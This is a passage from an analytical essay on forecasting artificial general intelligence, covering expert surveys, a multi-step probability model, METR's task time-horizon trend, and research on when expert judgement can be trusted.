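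Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with statements by company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that the milestone could come as early as 2026. Fortune noted that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. But the 76% were not answering a question about dates, so a researcher who expected someone to find the one missing idea within two years, and AGI to follow a year later, could truthfully have answered "very unlikely". Sarma and colleagues count the limits of current approaches as one of three main points of dispute behind AGI forecasts, alongside how fast capability rises and how fast society changes as a result.

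The sample is also smaller than it looks, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who chose the subject.

Self-selection matters most when respondents name a remedy. About 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. This claim goes further than doubting that scale is enough, because it specifies what else is needed. Yet 79% of the same group said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, and Cremer and Whittlestone warn that researchers may overrate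 the areas they work on. It would also be hard to prove these respondents wrong, because no one has a way to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic.

The report's chapter on physical AI contains a better example of a named obstacle. According to the chapter, text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers and readers share, and a machine can acquire this common sense only by interacting with the world. The claim would be false if a system trained only on text and video handled unfamiliar household objects sensibly. The same chapter reports no intrinsic obstacle so far to building machines with bodies that match human performance.

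### The gap that keeps appearing

Specialists who disagree about much else keep naming the inability to learn after training ends as a limit. Cremer's interviewees named it in 2019 and 2020, and the AAAI report listed it in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two generations of OpenAI's models at zero for long-term memory storage. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* reports that Hassabis also considers continual learning a missing breakthrough, together with "world models". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) includes it among seven problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve first. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (August 2026) still counts memory and adaptation among the persistent gaps.

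This agreement is probably the best evidence for the view. Hassabis has commercial reasons to sound optimistic and the academics do not, yet both named the same obstacle over a period of more than six years. They read one another's work, so their lists are not fully independent. Still, an official who asked several of these people what was missing would have heard a consistent answer.

The official would not have learned when the gap would close. *Continual Learning*, a commentary on the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, points out that forecasters can extrapolate from past progress in language or reasoning, but have no trend to work from for an ability that has stayed at zero. It concludes that this makes AGI timelines unknowable.

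Engineers may also find a way around a gap without closing it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got almost full marks on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles once software preserved its reasoning between steps. Preserving reasoning during a puzzle falls far short of lifelong learning, but the result shows that the system people build around a model may not share the model's limits.

### From a list to a probability

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made the fullest attempt to turn a list of obstacles into a forecast. They wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Both were specialists. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics, had advised semiconductor companies and done well in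 several forecasting competitions.

They define *transformative AGI* as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed at scale. A highly capable AI that cost more than human workers would not count, nor would self-driving vehicles, even if they had replaced every human driver. They list ten events that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen.

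| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier events | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below 25 dollars an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
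| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The five technical events lower the probability the most, to about 1%. The other five together have a 38% chance of going well. The running-cost event has the lowest probability of the ten, and the two writers' expertise is most relevant to it.

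They estimate that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations per second, and that 2023 computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. From long-run trends and the physics of transistors, they expect hardware to improve by at most a factor of about 100 within 15 years. That would still leave it about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, so AGI software would have to manage with about a thousandth of the brain's computation.

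Nobody knows whether a thousandth of the brain's computation is enough for AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess there is an 80% chance that AGI needs somewhere between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. A bell curve fitted to that guess, with factors of ten as the unit, gives about a 17% chance that a thousandth is enough, close to their 16%. The hardware half of the calculation resembles the engineer's figures for steel. The software half is a guess that spans eight factors of ten, and the result depends heavily on where that guess is centred. Someone who thinks AGI most likely needs a hundredth of the brain's computation would get 37% by the same method.

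Events since 2023 bear mainly on the first, second and fifth rows. The spending on hardware and energy that Fortune reports makes a large expansion of chips and power more likely. Sarma and colleagues found that progress in AI has moved forecasts of AGI earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which is a reason to raise the figure for algorithms. In May 2026, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* still treated learning from a human amount of experience as an unsolved problem. A few years without a derailing war or depression are little evidence about whether one will happen before 2043.

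These updates change the total less than one might expect. Raising the probabilities for both algorithms and chip production to 90% increases it only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Treating the first three rows as certain increases it to only about 10%.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Much of this pessimism comes from multiplying many probabilities together. Ten probabilities of 60% multiply to 0.6%, and ten of 80% multiply to 11%. A forecaster can therefore make almost any project look hopeless by dividing it into enough parts, even if each figure seems generous.

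Multiplying the separate chances is correct only if the events are independent, meaning that success in one does not change the chances of the others. The steps towards AGI have common causes. For example, fast progress in AI research attracts money for chips, and capable AI systems can help engineers design robots.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast one each of ten steps has a 90% chance, and in the slow one each has a 30% chance. Anyone who considers a single step will correctly give it 60%. But all ten succeed with probability

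½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%,

which is nearly thirty times the 0.6% that comes from multiplying ten figures of 60%. The first success suggests that this is the fast world, so the second step deserves 75%, the third 84%, and the later ones close to 90%. A forecaster who multiplied those figures would get the right answer.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that it could mislead by overlooking parallel paths to the goal or by using probabilities that ignore earlier successes. They deny that theirs does either. They say they kept the steps general to avoid assuming any particular algorithm. They also say they adjusted for earlier successes, and would have given much lower probabilities for cheap chips and new factories in a world that was not on its way to AGI. Some of their adjustments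 lower the odds, because they expect governments to regulate more as AGI approaches and rival powers to become more likely to start a war.

That is a good answer to the charge that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forgot about dependence, and their point about war and regulation is fair, since steps can hinder as well as help each other. But the fifth row is still difficult to fill in properly, because a person has to imagine a world that already has AGI algorithms, fast learning, low running costs and good robots, and then estimate how quickly that world builds factories. No specialist has experience of such a world. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves rank acceleration by AI second among their uncertainties about chip production.

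Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. One requires AGIs to learn faster than humans, because many human skills take years of practice with feedback. However, a machine that took ten years to learn surgery would have to learn it only once, because its owners could then copy it. With twenty years available, that slower path might be enough for some occupations.

An optimist can also reach a misleadingly high estimate by assuming independence. If five research programmes each have an independent 20% chance of reaching AGI by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But five programmes that all lacked continual learning might well fail together.

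## The view that a forecast does not need a list of obstacles

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to estimate the probabilities of ten events separately, some of them under conditions that nobody has experienced. A forecaster who extends a measured curve avoids that work. Computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades, although nobody could have listed in advance the inventions behind the improvement.

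Grace and colleagues made this argument in 2017, when they asked why AI experts should be able to foresee progress at all. They had reason to doubt it, because experts in a long study of political forecasts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they saw that programs had improved at solving logic problems, playing games and recognising images as regularly as computer hardware had improved, and they thought AI experts could use these trends in their forecasts.

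### How unpredictable advances add up

The goal in the earlier example is four known steps away, with an expected wait of 20 years and an 80% range of about 9 to 33 years. If the same 20 years of work consisted of 100 small advances that took ten weeks each on average, the 80% range would shrink to between 17.5 and 22.6 years, because early and late arrivals mostly cancel out. The range would be this narrow even though nobody can say what the 37th advance will be or when it will come.

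Delays cancel out only if they have no common cause and researchers can replace an idea that fails with another of similar value. If one advance is indispensable, progress on 99 others does not make up for its absence. A specialist may think AGI is impossible without continual learning, while a trend forecaster expects many small gains, with several ways around each difficulty.

People can also keep a trend regular by aiming for it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Gordon Moore found in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip followed a neat curve. The curve predicted progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association adopted it for its official technology roadmap, which gave chip makers a published pace to plan for. Such a trend may last longer than anyone could justify from the physics alone, but it depends on companies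 continuing to fund it.

### The chess forecast

The best-known success of the method in AI is a forecast about chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. A player who is D points behind an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

of the available points, so someone 400 points behind should get about 9%. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, it reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year that Deep Blue beat him.

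Russell and Norvig did not have to say which improvement would add the last few hundred points. A chess master in 1985 could probably have named several real weaknesses in the programs' play, but could not have used them to predict a date.

The conditions were unusually good, though. Kasparov had a rating, so the target was on the same scale as the data. The two authors also had thirty years of data and extrapolated only two years ahead. People remember this successful forecast, like Wilbur Wright's failed one, because of how it turned out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it an exception among AI forecasts, most of which had been inaccurate. They suggest that the others failed because they had vague targets, such as machine intelligence, for which no measure of progress exists.

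### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has developed a measure for general-purpose AI that is somewhat like a chess rating. This measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

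METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. It then pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do them as quickly as possible. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses experts' estimates.

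METR then gives each task to the AI system six times. As the research institute Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% ones.

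A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, and the system usually finishes them much faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

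The 2025 paper put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes, and its later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put that of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few tasks that long.

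Extrapolating from these figures takes one line of arithmetic. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every d months, then t months later it is

12 × 2^(t/d) hours.

A working month (about 167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away, and a working year (2,000 hours) is 7.4 doublings away. The table gives the resulting dates for three doubling times that METR has reported.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon of a working month | 50% horizon of a working year |
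|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend from 2019 to 2025) | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 4 months (early estimate for 2024) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 89 days (revised estimate from 2024 on) | January 2027 | November 2027 |

So far, extending the trend has underestimated progress. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in early 2025, a seven-month doubling time would have predicted just under three hours a year later, and a four-month doubling time just under seven. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, on a revised set of tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and forecast 24 hours instead. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. One case cannot settle how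 trend-based forecasters compare with experts in general, but here both the trend and an expert's adjustment to it underestimated progress.

### From 2% to 4%

The logistic curve also explains why people who watch test scores are often surprised. If a system scores 2% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and its successor scores 4%, both fail at nearly everything, and most observers would say little has changed. A rise from 10% to 20% looks like real progress. On the scale that a trend forecaster uses, the two increases are about the same size.

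That scale is the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. At 2% the odds are 1 to 49, and at 4% they are 1 to 24, about twice as good. Going from 10% to 20% improves the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. Chess ratings lead to the same conclusion. A player who expects to score 2% against the champion is 676 points behind, and one who expects 4% is 552 behind, a difference of 124 points. The difference between 10% and 20% is 141 points.

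If the odds of success double at regular intervals, a score that starts at 2% rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and then 72%. The system improves at the same rate throughout, but its score rises by two points in the first interval and 17 in the sixth. In METR's figures, the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which suggests that a system's horizon must become five times longer for its score on tasks of a given length to rise from 50% to 80%. That rise quadruples the odds. At that rate, going from 2% to 4% takes about 1.2 doublings of the horizon, and going from 10% to 20% takes about 1.4.

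A specialist who studies a system that scores 2% on a test can explain in detail why it fails, and may be right, but the low score does not show that progress has stalled. If the test has a hundred questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is only two more correct answers, which could come from luck or a couple of unusually easy questions. A forecaster needs a large test, or a similar rise on several tests, before treating the rise as a trend.

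### Which stretch of the curve to extend

In the table above, the date for reaching a time horizon of one working year varies by two and a half years depending on the doubling time. All three doubling times come from the same organisation and describe overlapping periods. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave seven months for the whole period since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) estimated 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

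The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks in the test as well as the dates covered. When METR (2026) revised its test in January 2026, its estimate for the same period, from 2024 onward, fell from 109 days to 89. METR acknowledged that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

Defenders of the measure can reply that any reasonable analysis finds fast exponential growth. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It also saw no sign of the slowdown that would justify an S-shaped curve. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the result depends on the human times, which METR treats as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation.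 A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might affect the slope.

A steady trend in human hours may also hide uneven increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If AI systems improve steadily, their progress will appear to speed up as they cross the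 easy range. This may explain some of the acceleration in 2024, but not the later rise from 50 minutes to 12 hours, which is entirely above that range.

The forecast starts from the latest time horizons, which are the least well measured. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and *How to game the METR plot* says that 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches one working month in July 2026 starting from the higher figure, or in October 2027 starting from the lower one.

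More data would narrow that range, but a forecaster still wouldn't know whether the faster trend will last, because that depends on its cause. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. If this produced the acceleration, growth should slow once spending can no longer rise so fast. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, a possibility that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines, growth may become even faster. Anyone who chooses between the rows of the table is taking a position on the cause, and so needs some of the specialist knowledge that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

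### Abilities that the curve does not measure

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, without the background knowledge of someone a year into the project. The AI systems it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR therefore warns that a system with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job.

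Tests on real work suggest the same thing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of general capabilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared horizons extrapolated from that index with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

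A trend forecaster can fairly answer that gaps of this size only delay milestones. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, including some far from programming, though the horizons were at different levels. If real work follows the same slope from a lower start, a factor of 33 is only five doublings. That would delay a milestone by 20 months if horizons double every four months, or by about three years if they double every seven. Most officials could accept an error of that size in a forecast of AGI. But the delay stays fixed only if the slopes are equal, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

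It is also hard to translate a point on a curve into an ability that people care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when particular capabilities will appear. A forecaster may be right that the horizon will reach a working month in 2027 and still not know whether such a system could run a laboratory or learn a new job. In chess, the target was Kasparov's rating, but to get a date for AGI from METR's curve, someone has to choose a task length that counts as enough. A person who chooses one month is assuming that no ability missing from the test will hold the system back, so the forecast still depends on a judgement about obstacles.

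### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect AI to improve faster on some tasks than on others. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, on which systems have improved rapidly. The three researchers had AI agents conduct open-ended research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

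The way models are trained makes such a gap plausible. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers find it harder to use when success is ill defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. A curve showing performance on verifiable tasks may therefore rise quickly for reasons that don't apply to the rest of a researcher's job.

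METR has begun to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

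These results show that the gap exists in 2026. They are much weaker evidence that it is growing, because measuring growth requires running the same open-ended test at several dates. Models could also be improving steadily and still score zero, if their designs are not yet good enough to be useful. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models. If they do, forecasters will also have a trend for open-ended work, and within a few years they should be able to compare the two rates of progress.

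Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, more than progress in capabilities does. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is like electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in their sense. This view is compatible with a steep capability curve, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but it affects what a capability forecast can be used for. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A health ministry that wants to know when patients will benefit needs an estimate of how fast trials can change, which measurements of AI systems will not provide.

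## When experts in any field can be trusted

Anyone who wants a date for AGI has to rely on somebody's judgement. A trend forecaster must decide what task length is enough for AGI, and a reader of specialists' lists of obstacles must decide which are real. Psychologists and risk analysts have measured expert judgement in other professions for decades and found it excellent in some and nearly worthless in others. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under identifiable conditions.

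### A regular environment and prompt feedback

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman came to the study of expert judgement from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who usually considered a single plan that their experience suggested and checked it by imagining how it would unfold. Others in his tradition had studied nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Kahneman, as a young man in the Israeli army, had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

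Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and a commander who has attended many fires can learn to notice it. Public information about a company doesn't help an expert predict its share price, because traders would already have acted on it.

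A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Poker players lose many good bets, but skill improves their results over time. Quick feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them himself.

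Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their evidence fits together well, even if it is sparse and weak. They advise judging experts by their environment and their history of learning it.

They also found that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but very little on long-term ones. Their success with short-term judgements can make them overconfident about long-term ones.

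AI researchers run experiments and soon learn whether a change to a system helped, so they can develop a feel for which methods will work on the systems they use. But HLMI has not yet arrived, so none of them has been able to check a forecast of its arrival against the actual date. Years of laboratory work may therefore make researchers more confident in their forecasts without making those forecasts more accurate.

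However, the two conditions apply to intuition, and not every expert claim relies on intuition. An engineer who says that a 10-kilometre suspension bridge needs a stronger material than steel can show the calculation, and a newcomer can check it. Likewise, when an expert names an obstacle in AI, the claim deserves as much trust as the argument and experiments behind it. An expert's feeling that a goal is difficult comes without an argument, so it deserves little trust unless the expert has had practice and feedback with that kind of goal.

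### Shanteau's list

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that researchers who thought poorly of experts had mainly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had studied experts in static subjects such as physics. Shanteau concluded that the researchers disagreed because they had looked at different kinds of work.

In Shanteau's review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Grain inspectors judge an object that stays still and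 can be tested. Psychiatrists have more prestige and years of training than grain inspectors, so neither of those separates the two groups.

Shanteau looked for features of the work that would explain the difference. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) arranged these features as ten contrasts and applied them to forecasts of human-level AI.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
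|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree on what they are looking at |
| The problem is more predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
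| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can divide the problem into parts | They cannot divide it |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The only feature Armstrong and Sotala found that clearly favoured people who predict the date of human-level AI was that everybody expects them to make errors. These forecasters are predicting a machine that has never existed and whose properties are unclear, and most never learn how well they did. Armstrong and Sotala were unsure how to classify some features, such as whether predicting human-level AI means judging a thing or judging behaviour.

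Forecasters can improve some of the conditions for reliable judgement by dividing the problem into parts, building an explicit model, or making interim predictions that they can check soon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split transformative AGI into ten events. That made their reasoning easier to criticise, but they still had no feedback on how fast a world with AGI would build chip factories.

### Political experts and newspaper readers

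The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts who lack good feedback. Starting in the 1980s, he recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected tens of thousands of forecasts from them. For a typical question, they gave the probability of each of three possible futures, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock then compared the forecasts with what happened.

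According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. They blame the subject rather than the experts, arguing that large historical developments depend on too many accidents for anyone to foresee. As an example, they ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

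That may be too strong, because experts could also fail to beat newspaper readers if the subject had regularities but nobody had received enough feedback to learn them. Later forecasting tournaments asked shorter-term questions about world affairs and scored the answers, and some participants did well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite that work as a reason to hope that people can forecast even the parts of AI progress that are hard to measure.

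Technology also depends less on individuals than politics does. If the Wright brothers had never worked on flight, someone else would probably have flown within a decade or two, since Chanute, Farman and Blériot were working on the same problem. Tetlock's result is therefore better evidence against confident long-range forecasts made without feedback than against technological forecasts.

Energy forecasting is closer to the case of AI. In 2021 Jing Meng and co-authors compared past forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Simple models that extended past cost trends did better overall than the experts, but both underestimated progress for nearly all the technologies. The experts were forecasting well-defined technologies, such as solar panels and wind turbines, and had decades of price data, so their task was much easier than forecasting HLMI.

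### Testing experts before believing them

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear safety, developed a way to find out which experts to trust on a particular subject. He treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes the procedure.

An analyst asks experts a mix of two kinds of question. The *target questions* are the ones the client needs answered, and nobody can look up their answers. The *calibration questions* come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or will know them soon, but the experts don't. For example, they might ask for figures from a report that hasn't come out yet. For every question, each expert gives three numbers: a median, a low value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The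 expert thus claims to be 90% sure that the truth lies between the low and high values.

Suppose that two experts on batteries, Ana and Ben, each answer ten calibration questions. If their claims are right, each should expect about one true value to fall outside the ten ranges. Ana has one outside and Ben has four. The analyst asks how often an expert whose claims were correct would do this badly or worse through bad luck:

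Ana: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Ben: P(4 or more misses out of 10) ≈ 0.013

These are their scores for *statistical accuracy*. (Cooke's full version also considers how the true values fall around the medians.) An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also gives each expert an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose Ben's is 3 and Ana's is 1. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives Ana 0.65 and Ben 0.039, so Ana gets 94% of the weight and Ben 6%.

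The client wants to know whether batteries will fall below a certain price by 2030. Ana's answers imply a 30% chance and Ben's imply 90%. A plain average gives 60%, and the weighted average gives about 33%. Cooke's method also gives zero weight to any expert whose statistical accuracy is below a set minimum. If Ben's is, the answer is Ana's 30%.

In real studies, the differences between experts are often much larger than this. Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine specialists on the North American Great Lakes, all with strong qualifications, who estimated the damage from invasive species. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two received any weight.

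*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 such studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, a common threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Most panels still included one or two people who scored above that threshold.

To check whether the weights help on new questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated them from 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted combination scored better on average than the equally weighted one. It was slightly less accurate statistically, but its ranges were narrow enough to make up for that.

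They also tested whether the good experts had simply been lucky, by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the scores, shuffling should make little difference, and the original panel's average accuracy should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20, so some experts are better than others at judging what they don't know.

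Without a test, it is hard to tell which experts will perform well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts rated one another. The ratings matched years of experience and publication record, but not performance. Scores on general-knowledge questions also fail to predict how someone will do on questions from their own field.

Clients can get better predictions without scoring the experts by asking them for ranges instead of single best guesses. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights and taking the median improved predictions by 46% over combining their best guesses. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%.

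Cooke helped write all of these assessments of his own method, though the data on experts up to 2006 are public and others have analysed them. A more serious limit for AI is that the tests rely on calibration questions, because analysts seldom learn the answers to the target questions. The tests show that skill carries over between similar questions in the same study. The Great Lakes specialists answered calibration questions about fishing and water costs in 2006, then estimated the same quantities for 2025. An AI researcher could answer calibration questions about next year's test scores, but HLMI is a different and more distant quantity. Colson and Cooke warn that clients will reject the weights if they don't believe the calibration questions indicate skill on the target questions.

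### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Nobody has scored forecasts of human-level AI in this way, because that would require human-level AI to exist. Armstrong and Sotala instead looked for signs of skill in the forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

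Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. For a collection of opinions, he took the median expert's estimate. Phrases like "within thirty years" required a judgement call, since they could mean a range or an end date.

Armstrong and Sotala reported 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts. The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Human-level AI was between 16 and 25 years away according to 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts. Fifteen older predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of dates. They rejected the claim that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell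 within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.
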